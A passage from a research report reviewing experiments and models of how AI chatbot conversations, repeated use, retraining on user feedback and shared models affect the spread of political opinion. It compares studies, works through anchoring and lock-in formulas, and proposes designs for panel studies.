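Each group moved toward the priorities of the version it worked with. Simple moderation can't explain this, because the two versions had opposite effects. A model's slant can therefore change people's choices, at least when researchers strongly instruct the model to take a side.

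It is less certain that people converged on the model's position. If they did, those who started furthest from it should have moved the most. On topics that conservatives tend to favour, the conservative version did move Democrats much more than Republicans, with coefficients of 0.98 and 0.19 relative to the neutral version. But the liberal version moved both parties left by almost the same amount (0.85 and 0.79). On topics that liberals favour, the conservative version also moved both parties almost equally (1.44 and 1.42). In these last two cases, the average opinion shifted but the gap between the parties barely changed.

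Fisher and colleagues checked the models' slant with a general political test, which doesn't show where the models fall on the scales that participants used. The published results therefore show the direction of influence, but not the fixed points or how much of the pull was toward the model.

### Slant that nobody asked for

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether a model can influence opinion without being instructed to. The experiment, described in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), used two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for better representation of ethnic minorities in academia. Some of the 1,912 participants read GPT-4o's default summaries of these events, some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries that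 GPT-4o had written with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant.

People who read the default summaries gave more liberal opinions about the events than people who read Wikipedia. The difference was small, roughly that between leaning moderate and leaning somewhat liberal. But reading a default summary is closer to everyday use than using a chatbot set up to promote a political view, because people often ask for a summary of something they know little about.

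The comparison shows that the two texts had different effects, but Wikipedia has its own framing. Participants also only read the texts and didn't converse with the model. The result is a shift in average opinion, which doesn't establish whether opinions converged. The deliberately slanted summaries offer a hint about that. The liberal ones moved readers of every ideology to the left, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives. If the second pattern holds up, a conservative source would widen the gap by moving people who were already on its side. That resembles the bounded-confidence models, in which people listen only to views near their own.

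### Changes in feelings without changes in position

Some experiments reduced political hostility without changing opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party. When the chatbot claimed to support the other party but agreed with the participant, the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other was 11% smaller than when it agreed with them and claimed to support their own party. They also thought the other party's views were closer to their own. Their positions on the issue didn't change, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

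This is a third meaning of "depolarization", which concerns how people regard their opponents. A figure for it doesn't measure the spread of opinion, because people could like their opponents more while disagreeing with them just as much. Many would consider that the best outcome.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from an experiment with 527 Americans. Participants argued for or against their own view, either in an essay or with a chatbot that took the opposite side. Those who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further toward the other side than those who defended it in an essay. For participants who argued against their own view, the chatbot worked no better than the essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparisons between chatbot and essay are imprecise.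 As in Hruschka and Appel's study, the chatbot's position depended on the participant's, so it could not have drawn everyone toward the same position.

### Why the results disagree

The main experiments differ in their instructions to the chatbot and in what they measured.

| Experiment | Chatbot's instructions | Mean shift | Spread | Gap or extremity | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeliberationBench* | Keep its name secret | In the same direction as the polls | Up 0.10 to 0.11 | Party gap unchanged | Not reported, but the data are public |
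| Conlon and Schwardmann | Behave like an ordinary assistant | Near zero, averaged over tasks | Not reported | Gap between leanings down 21% | Midway between the groups, averaged over tasks |
| Walter, Ukraine | Move people to 4 | Slight, toward less support | No standard deviation reported | Party gap down 15% | About 3.6, consistent with 4 |
| Hruschka and Appel | Argue against the user | Not reported | Not reported | Extremity down about 0.3 points | None in common |
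| Fisher and colleagues | Take a side | Toward the chatbot's side | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shu and colleagues | None for the default summaries | Toward liberal opinions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The chatbots' instructions explain part of the pattern. Walter's chatbot and Hruschka and Appel's both challenged everyone who held a strong view, and people's views became less extreme. An ordinary assistant may challenge users only if they want it to. In *DeliberationBench*, the suggested opening message asked the model to be a "discussion partner" and help the user explore their own views, which does little to invite disagreement. But Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was also an ordinary assistant, and it still brought people's opinions closer together.

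The choice of measure explains some of the remaining difference. A 21% fall in the gap between leanings implies a fall of only about 5% in the standard deviation, which small differences in how people respond could hide. It can't explain all of it, because the gap between the parties didn't shrink in *DeliberationBench* either. The interval for the change in that gap was −0.13 to +0.19 points, so a 21% fall is possible only if Democrats and Republicans started within about 0.6 points of each other on average, which is unlikely for questions about taxes and climate policy.

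*DeliberationBench* suggests that sycophancy kept its participants' opinions apart. Sycophancy may have contributed, but the study didn't test this, and the ordinary chatbot in the 30 tasks was sycophantic too. For sycophancy to explain the difference, models would have to be considerably more one-sided about politics than about saving or tax. That is possible, and scoring the transcripts from both settings in the same way would settle it.

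The contrast with deliberative polls may have a simpler cause. Poll participants read the same briefing and talk to each other, and people who average one another's opinions converge even without a common source. Chatbot users each talk to the chatbot alone and ask different questions, which adds individual differences that a shared briefing would reduce.

Familiarity with the topic is the most plausible reason ordinary chatbots had such different effects in the two large experiments. People in the 30 tasks had formed their leaning only a minute or two earlier, so they had little reason to stick to it, whereas opinions about taxes or voting rules are often years old and tied to a party. Conlon and Schwardmann's data hint at this. The gap fell by 0.36 standard deviations among people who had at first misunderstood the task and by 0.19 among the rest, though the difference wasn't significant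 (p = 0.14). Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics, such as a wildlife law from 1900, and their chatbots shifted the opinions of members of both parties. A direct test would have the same people discuss a familiar issue and an unfamiliar one with the same chatbot, and would record their opinions on a numbered scale before and after each conversation.

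## What repeated use and retraining add

Most experiments so far have tested a single conversation. People who use chatbots regularly may discuss the same issue many times, and small shifts in opinion could add up, fade before the next conversation, or level off once the fading between conversations cancels each new shift. Developers also retrain chatbots on what users write, so the point toward which opinions shift may move as well.

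### How much of a shift lasts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. More than 2,300 people rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points toward him, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward her.

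The researchers surveyed the same people again more than a month later. They used a regression to predict each person's total change since the start from their immediate change. The coefficient was 0.34, so a person who had moved 10 points right after the conversation was, on average, still about 3.4 points from where they began. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, treats this as an answer to critics who suspect such shifts are volatile and inconsequential.

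Careless answers can produce a similar coefficient, which weakens the regression as evidence. If nobody's opinion ever changed and 85% of the variance in answers reflected real differences between people, the coefficient would still be 0.46, because two imperfect answers predict a third better than one does. Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, but the simulated people answered the first two surveys without error.

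Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained, but this was not significantly different from zero. But the stated probability of voting for Harris was still 3 points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot (p = 0.02).

Other experiments found similarly lasting effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Walter's chatbot also had an effect after a month.

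In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to persuade people on ten British policy issues, and 2,782 participants rated their agreement again 5 to 10 months later. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% remained. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect.

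Together, these results suggest that opinion shifts fade more slowly as time passes. If a shift lost two thirds of its size every month, less than 1% would remain after five months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. All of them used chatbots instructed to persuade, so the effects of an ordinary chatbot may fade faster or more slowly.

Changes in feelings toward opponents seem to fade faster than changes in opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Immediately afterwards, their warmth toward Republicans was 0.46 standard deviations higher than a control group's. A week later, the difference was only 0.05 and not statistically significant.

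In one experiment, a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments seems to have grown over time. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to lower ratings that were above the midpoint of 5 and raise those below it, and four with a neutral chatbot. Forty-seven people rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

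High ratings fell by 0.50 points immediately and were 0.67 below their starting level after two weeks. But ratings of the scenarios that people discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell, to 0.03 below their starting level immediately and 0.20 below it after two weeks. The difference was 0.47 both times, so this effect lasted without growing. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but the second rise wasn't significant and only 26 people had such ratings.

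Teng and colleagues sorted the scenarios by their starting ratings, so some of the movement could be regression to the mean, though they report that further checks ruled this out. Because the chatbot pushed everyone toward the midpoint, the experiment can't show how long a pull toward a model's own position would last.

### Whether small shifts add up

Persistence determines how far repeated conversations can move people. Suppose that people drift back toward their original opinion between conversations, and that a share r of their total shift remains when the next one starts. This is the earlier anchoring model, with r equal to 1 minus the anchoring weight. In the long run, people settle at the following share of the distance from their original opinion to the fixed point:

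long-run shift = r(1 − b)/(1 − r·b)

The table uses a pull (1 − b) of 10% and assumes that shifts fade at a constant rate, with 34% remaining after a month.

| Time between conversations | Share left when the next one starts | Long-run shift toward the fixed point | Spread left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 34% | 5% | 95% |
| A week | 78% | 26% | 74% |
| A day | 96.5% | 73% | 27% |

The same chatbot could therefore have almost no lasting effect on occasional users but a very large one on people who discuss an issue with it every day. However, the weekly and daily figures are probably too high. Less than 78% of a shift remains after a week if fading is fastest at first, and a tenth conversation about rent control may contain few arguments the user hasn't already heard.

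A small permanent effect would remove the limit. Suppose that 14% of each shift never fades and the rest disappears before the next conversation. Each conversation then permanently moves people 1.4% of the way to the fixed point, and 50 conversations cut the spread of opinions in half. But if the 14% also fades, more slowly than the rest, the spread levels off. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by following people up after one conversation unless they continue for years.

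Trials of repeated use that measure political opinions are hard to find, and no known trial has tracked the spread of political opinion over months of ordinary chatbot use. Zhu and colleagues invited participants back for a second session of political argument, and 350 of the original 527 completed it, but two sessions are very different from regular use. The best evidence that an AI's influence can accumulate comes from nonpolitical judgments.

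### Repeated exposure to a biased AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

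A new group then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, which closed nearly three quarters of the gap between them and the network. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it. No such bias developed in a group that saw other people's answers instead.

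Repetition can also make people more accurate. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. When they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, their own estimates became 5 points too high on average, and the error grew from block to block. With an accurate algorithm, their estimates similarly became more accurate over time.

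These experiments show that an AI's influence can build up over a few hundred trials, but people probably hold political opinions much more firmly than snap judgments of unfamiliar faces. The face experiment also ran the feedback loop only once. The network learned from one group and influenced another, but Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain it on the second group's answers.

### When the chatbot learns from its users

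Retraining on users' messages or feedback can move a chatbot toward its users while they move toward it. Suppose the chatbot is at 8 and its users average 5. In each period, the users move 10% of the way toward the chatbot, and retraining moves the chatbot 10% of the way toward their average. After one period the users average 5.3 and the chatbot is at 7.7. They eventually meet at 6.5. If g is the share of the distance that retraining covers in each period, then

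meeting point = (g × users' average + pull × chatbot's position)/(g + pull)

With g at 30% instead of 10%, they meet at 5.75. Retraining therefore keeps the average closer to where it started, but it doesn't preserve the diversity of opinion. Without anchoring, a 10% pull shrinks the spread by 10% per period whether or not the chatbot's position moves, so even a chatbot that always matched its users' average would eventually bring them all into agreement.

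The formula also assumes that the chatbot learns the average correctly. In the experiment with faces, the network exaggerated its users' bias because their answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on labels that were accurate apart from a 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because the labels had no other pattern and always choosing the more common answer predicted them best. A chatbot that learned from inconsistent political opinions in the same way could turn a slim majority view into its standard answer.

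### How feedback could make people confident in a false belief

Averaging opinions leaves out how confident people are. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots can make a population confident in a false belief by presenting people's own opinions back to them as new evidence. They use "lock-in" to mean that the belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

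In their model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the effect of immigration on wages, and makes a new, imperfect measurement at each step. A belief's precision is 1 divided by its variance, and it grows with every independent measurement. By Bayes' theorem, a person who learns someone else's belief should average the two beliefs, weighting each by its precision. The combined belief's precision is the sum of the two precisions.

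Adding the precisions is correct only if the two beliefs rest on separate evidence. Suppose a person has made 10 measurements, and a chatbot with no evidence of its own adopts that person's belief. If the person then asks the chatbot and counts its agreement as 10 more measurements, they will be as confident as if they had made 20. If the chatbot learns this stronger belief and repeats it, the total becomes 30.

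Qiu and colleagues describe who trusts whom with a trust matrix, W. Each entry is the weight that one participant gives to the precision another reports. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means taking its precision at face value. For one chatbot and two people, the matrix is:

| Who learns | From the chatbot | From person 1 | From person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
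| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

Here λ₁ is the chatbot's trust in each person, which represents how strongly it learns from user feedback, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the chatbot. (Neither is the anchoring weight λ.) The zeros between the two people mean that they don't talk to each other. If q is the list of everyone's current precisions and p is the list of precisions from their own measurements, then

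q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W·q(t)

Lock-in occurs when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. This threshold comes from tracing one unit of precision from the chatbot to people and back. Each of the N − 1 people who hear the chatbot counts that unit as λ₂ units. The chatbot then learns from all of them and gives each person's share a weight of λ₁, so the original unit returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The amount that returns grows with each round if this product is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is below 1.

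With 101 agents, meaning one chatbot and 100 people, the threshold is

100 × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

Trust of 0.1 in both directions is just enough to reach the threshold. If both values are 0.09, each trip around the loop leaves 81% of the echo, and only 12% remains after ten trips. If both are 0.11, each trip makes the echo 21% larger, and after ten trips it is 6.7 times its original size. The echo then outgrows the precision from new measurements, which increases only in proportion to time, so the earliest measurements and their errors come to dominate everyone's belief.

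Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the true value when the product is at or below the threshold, and that the probability of convergence on the true value is zero when the product is above it. In all 15 of their simulations with a product of 1.1, the population became confident in a wrong value.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. If a single measurement is typically off by 3 points, the average of 100 people's first measurements is typically off by only 0.3, so the population could lock in a nearly correct answer. A large error is more likely if people start with the same misconception, which the model rules out by assuming independent errors. Even a nearly correct belief could cause trouble later, because an overconfident population would barely change its belief if the truth changed.

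Popularity alone does not guarantee that a chatbot meets the threshold for lock-in. With a million users, trust of 0.001 in both directions would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow. A poll of five million people, for example, may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If a chatbot gives all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is simply λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. The theorem also leaves out fact-checking and knowledge that a model gains independently of its users, both of which work against lock-in.

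### Tests of the lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They used 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate people, with starting opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy summarized all the opinions and presented the summary as an expert view, and the simulated people then revised their opinions. On all four topics, opinions gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

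Accurate averaging can't move a population from the middle to one end, so the models must have added something of their own. Dhayalkar (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, which measured how eight small models changed their beliefs in 73,080 exchanges with another agent. Some models moved past both opinions or away from the other agent's, which ordinary averaging doesn't allow. In simulated populations of 10,000 agents, the outcome depended on how messages were worded and on each model's tendency to drift in one direction, and hardly at all on the structure of the network.

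Such a drift can be tiny in each round and still add up. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rise of 0.02 per round moves the average opinion from 5 to 9 in 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues' simulated people could therefore have ended up at an extreme without any double-counting.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts are far apart on the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

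The diversity of these concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers then tested whether the trend turned downward when a new version replaced an old one, as it should if retraining on users' data narrows what people write. On the main measure, it did at all three updates with enough data. For the last update of GPT-3.5, however, four of the six measures showed no significant change. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two fell significantly.

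The drop in diversity could have several other explanations. People may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. A new version also has different abilities, which can change what people use it for even if it learned nothing from their opinions. Qiu and colleagues controlled for many such factors in their analysis of active users, but say they don't know why diversity dropped.

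WildChat also measures which concepts come up, not what people think about them. If two users with opinions of 1 and 9 both ask about immigration restrictions, their messages look alike even though they disagree. Users could write about a wider range of subjects while their opinions converged. So the WildChat results are a reason to study retraining, but they don't show that the spread of opinion has shrunk.

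### Why simulated users can't settle the question

Simulations are appealing because researchers don't have to wait a year for results. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions, using language models for both the people and the chatbot. Neutral chatbots had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups. Personalization increased the influence of chatbots that agreed or disagreed with the user. They present these findings as hypotheses, which is sensible because models and people change their minds so differently.

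In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared opinion changes in people with those simulated by language models. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each participant. When the models were given the participants' real starting opinions, five of the six showed no significant bias in the average final opinion. But most gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones, and with all of them the simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, usually in smaller steps. When the models also had to predict the starting opinions, all six failed to reproduce people's final ones.

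The second failure is especially serious for studies of repeated use. Each round of a simulation after the first starts from opinions the model produced, so errors can build up. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

Models also tend to conform more than people do. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, had 12 models repeat an experiment in which 341 people rated statements about immigration and fuel, saw other participants' ratings and could revise their own. The correlation between people's distance from the others' average and their change of opinion was about 0.3. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher for eight.

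Small errors of this kind compound over many rounds. If a conversation moves real people 1% of the way toward a fixed point but moves simulated users 3%, then after 50 conversations without anchoring, 61% of the real spread remains but only 22% of the simulated spread. The direction of the error also depends on the model. The models in Pohl and colleagues' study leaned toward neutral answers, while Qiu and colleagues' simulated people ended up at the extremes. A simulation could therefore show moderation or a pull toward one side just because of the model that plays the users, which is also a concern about Burn-Murdoch's analysis.

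### What a panel study should record

A panel study surveys the same people several times. To test whether shifts accumulate, researchers need to record opinions before and after a conversation in each round. The table shows why, using an example in which the population's average opinion starts at 4, the chatbot's view is at 7, and each conversation moves people 10% of the way toward the chatbot's view. In the last row, a new version with a view at 3 replaces the chatbot after the first conversation.

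| Average opinion | Before 1st | After 1st | Before 2nd | After 2nd | Before 3rd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts add up | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.81 |
| Two thirds of the shift fades each time | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.13 | 4.42 |
| Shifts last, but the chatbot moves to 3 | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.05 |

If researchers surveyed people only before the first and third conversations, fading and a change in the chatbot's position would produce almost the same average (4.13 and 4.17). The surveys in between distinguish them, because fading lowers the average between conversations, while a change in the chatbot's position changes the direction in which opinions move during conversations.

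Each wave should therefore record:

- **Opinions on several questions, before and after the conversation.** These give the mean shift, spread, slope and fixed point for each wave.
- **The same opinions in a control group.** These show how much of the apparent persistence comes from careless answers.
- **The chatbot's position.** Researchers should repeat the same prompts each time, on the version that participants are then using.
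- **Actual use.** Logs should show how often each person discussed the issue, and with which products.
- **Confidence and sources.** If people become more certain without meeting any new evidence, they may be double-counting their own opinions.
- **Who has dropped out.** Departures can look like convergence, and they mount up over many waves.

Researchers should also randomly assign how often people discuss the issue with the chatbot. Heavy users differ from occasional users in many ways, so if people choose their own level of use, comparing them can't show that frequency caused any difference in their opinions.

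Such a study has to be large. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the one-third of a shift that remains after a month takes nine times as many people as detecting the original shift. Detecting the 14% that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' study takes about 50 times as many. If the effects of regular conversations add up, the combined shift would be easier to detect.

Testing the effect of retraining requires another comparison, between people who use a frozen version of the chatbot and people who use one that the developer keeps updating. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are well placed to run randomized experiments, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. If the fixed point moves only in the group with the updated chatbot, the updates are responsible. To find out whether the cause was users' data or some other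 change to the model, a developer would have to train two versions that differ only in whether they learned from users.

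## What is lost when many people consult the same few models

Most studies so far concern one chatbot at a time, but people use several. If the chatbots' answers differ, the population may keep some of the disagreement that each chatbot removes among its own users. The choice of chatbot makes little difference if the models give nearly the same answers.

### Monoculture in hiring

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and the theory of it comes from hiring. The usual worry is that one flaw will affect everyone who uses the algorithm at once, as one disease can wipe out a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

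In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, their lists are identical, so the second firm to hire has to take the runner-up. If that firm used its own recruiters instead, it would often get their first choice.

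The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list.
- The later firm does better if the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms use it, both make worse hires than if they had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

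The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates, the total quality of the hires can fall by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another it can help. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, everyone gains from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

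Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at applicants instead of firms. They count the applicants rejected by every employer and divide by the number expected if employers rejected people independently. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, one applicant in eight is rejected by all three. If the employers all use the same algorithm, half of the applicants are rejected by all three, so the ratio is 4.

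To test whether shared ingredients raise this ratio, they trained models on American census records and German credit records. Models trained on the same records generally failed on the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one. The method of adaptation also mattered, so models with a common origin don't necessarily produce the same results. This fits the earlier finding that Grok and GPT are on opposite sides of the centre despite similar training text.

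### From hiring decisions to opinions

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't apply to opinions, because the loss it describes comes from firms competing for scarce candidates. Only one firm can hire the best applicant, but any number of people can hold the correct view about a vaccine. The firms in the theorem also follow their rankings completely, whereas a chatbot's user moves only part of the way toward its answer.

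When people make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out in the group's overall judgment, but an error they all took from the same source remains.

An opinion that no chatbot presents fairly is like the applicant whom every employer rejects. Suppose five chatbots each leave a minority view out of half their answers. If they do so independently, someone who asks all five will miss the view only about 3% of the time. But that person will miss it half the time if the chatbots all omit it on the same questions, and asking more than one won't help.

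### Variance within and between models

Suppose that chance decides which model each person uses, and that each model's fixed point equals its position. The variance of opinion after a conversation then has two parts:

variance after = b²·variance before + (1 − b)²·variance of the models' positions

The first part is disagreement among people who use the same model. The other is disagreement between the users of different models.

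The table starts from the earlier population, which has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, with Democrats averaging 2 and Republicans averaging 6. It gives the standard deviation of opinion afterwards.

| Who uses which model | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one model at 6 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| Half use a model at 4 and half a model at 8, at random | 2.43 | 1.71 |
| Democrats use the model at 4, Republicans the model at 8 | 2.68 | 2.05 |

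With a slope of 0.8, replacing the single model with two very different ones preserves almost no extra disagreement. The same change nearly triples the spread of opinions when the slope is 0.2, which means a stronger pull. Variety among models therefore matters only when the pull is strong, because models that barely move people can't do much to keep their opinions apart.

No experiment in this report found a slope as low as 0.2 after one conversation, but seven conversations with a 20% pull would produce a slope of about 0.21 (0.8⁷) if nothing anchored people's opinions. That calculation assumes that people keep using the same model, in which case the spread of opinions would settle at 2, the standard deviation of the models' positions. If people instead picked one of the two models at random each time, the models' pulls would tend to cancel out over many conversations, and the spread would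 settle at about 0.67.

People who don't use chatbots also preserve some variety. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for the diversity of stories or ideas when a share p of the population uses an AI:

diversity = (1 − p)²·(difference between two non-users) + p²·(difference between two users) + 2p(1 − p)·(difference between a user and a non-user)

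It works for opinions too, with the squared difference between two people's positions as the measure. With a single model at 6 and a slope of 0.2, the standard deviation falls from 3 to 2.31 when half the population uses the model, and to 0.60 when everyone does. Most of the loss comes from the later adopters. With a model at 10, the standard deviation first rises, reaching 3.23 at half adoption, because users move away from non-users. A survey at that point would make it look as if the chatbot was driving people apart, although full adoption would still bring the standard deviation down to 0.60.

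### When users choose a model that suits their politics

In the last row of the first table, the gap between the parties stays at 4 for either slope, because the two models are as far apart as the parties were. But opinions within each party converge, and with a slope of 0.2 their standard deviation falls from 2.2 to 0.4. DiMaggio and colleagues thought this combination was the most likely to cause conflict. If the models were eight points apart instead of four, a slope of 0.8 would widen the party gap to 4.8.

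Actual users are much less divided. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems, chose one to use, and were paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, and the parties' choices differed by about 20 percentage points. In the example, that could mean 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats use the model at 8. With a slope of 0.8, the party gap would then fall from 4 to 3.36, compared with 3.2 if politics played no part in the choice, so sorting of this size slows convergence only a little.

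It could grow if developers retrain each model on feedback from its own users. To test this, the researchers took pairs of identical small models and trained one copy on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ strongly. The two copies gave different answers to 12% of the questions with Mistral-7B and 41% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in every run the differences were, on average, in the expected political direction. With Qwen, the differences extended to whole subjects that the researchers had left out of the training.

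The researchers also simulated a market with 5,000 users and four models that started out nearly alike. Small differences between the models attracted slightly different users, whose feedback drove the models further apart. The models then attracted even more distinct groups of users. This happened only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The cycle is still hypothetical. An audience that is 90% from one party is far more lopsided than the choices in the experiment suggest, and nobody has shown that people would notice the differences this training creates and switch models because of them.

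Developers could prevent the spiral by pooling feedback from both parties. In a test with one very small model, the two copies differed on 32% of questions with separate feedback and on 4% with fully pooled feedback. But pooling gives everyone much the same model, which brings back the monoculture. The researchers point out that somebody then has to decide whose preferences define the shared target.

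### How alike the models' answers are

In the example, the positions of the models at 4 and 8 have a standard deviation of 2. Real models may be about that far apart on individual questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from a Swiss voter guide and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 fell in one narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre. Agreement was 92.3% among leading models and 88.6% among politicians from the same party.

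An agreement score of 92.3% still means a typical difference of 2.8 points between two models on a 0-to-10 scale, or a standard deviation of about 2 across models, because the score is based on squared differences. The questionnaire has no neutral option, which exaggerates small differences, so the true differences are probably smaller.

Models' overall political leanings vary less than their individual answers, because a model can be to the left of other models on one issue and to the right on another. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), a range covering a tenth of the scale. The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, and its scores varied much more. A person who switches between the other seven would hardly change the general slant of the answers they get. This may be one reason the six models in *DeliberationBench*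 had such similar effects on opinion.

Models that give similar answers to a questionnaire can give very different advice about an actual vote. Barmettler also gave leading models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or a no. GPT-5.4's answers matched the voters' decision in 98% of cases and Grok's in 60%, though GPT-5.4's score may be inflated because its training data could include the results. Grok answered yes only three times and Mistral eight times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

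Models offer little variety of opinion on some disputes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested judged Ukraine to be justified in its war with Russia, though they differed on other topics. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair that took the same side on every issue.

Models can also give very similar answers outside politics. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name, in one word, a member of each of 95 categories, such as trees and tools, and then to pick any word at all. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the freely chosen words. On 28 of the 96 questions, at least 80% of the answers were the same. People's answers were less concentrated than the models' in 18 of the 20 categories where the two could be compared.

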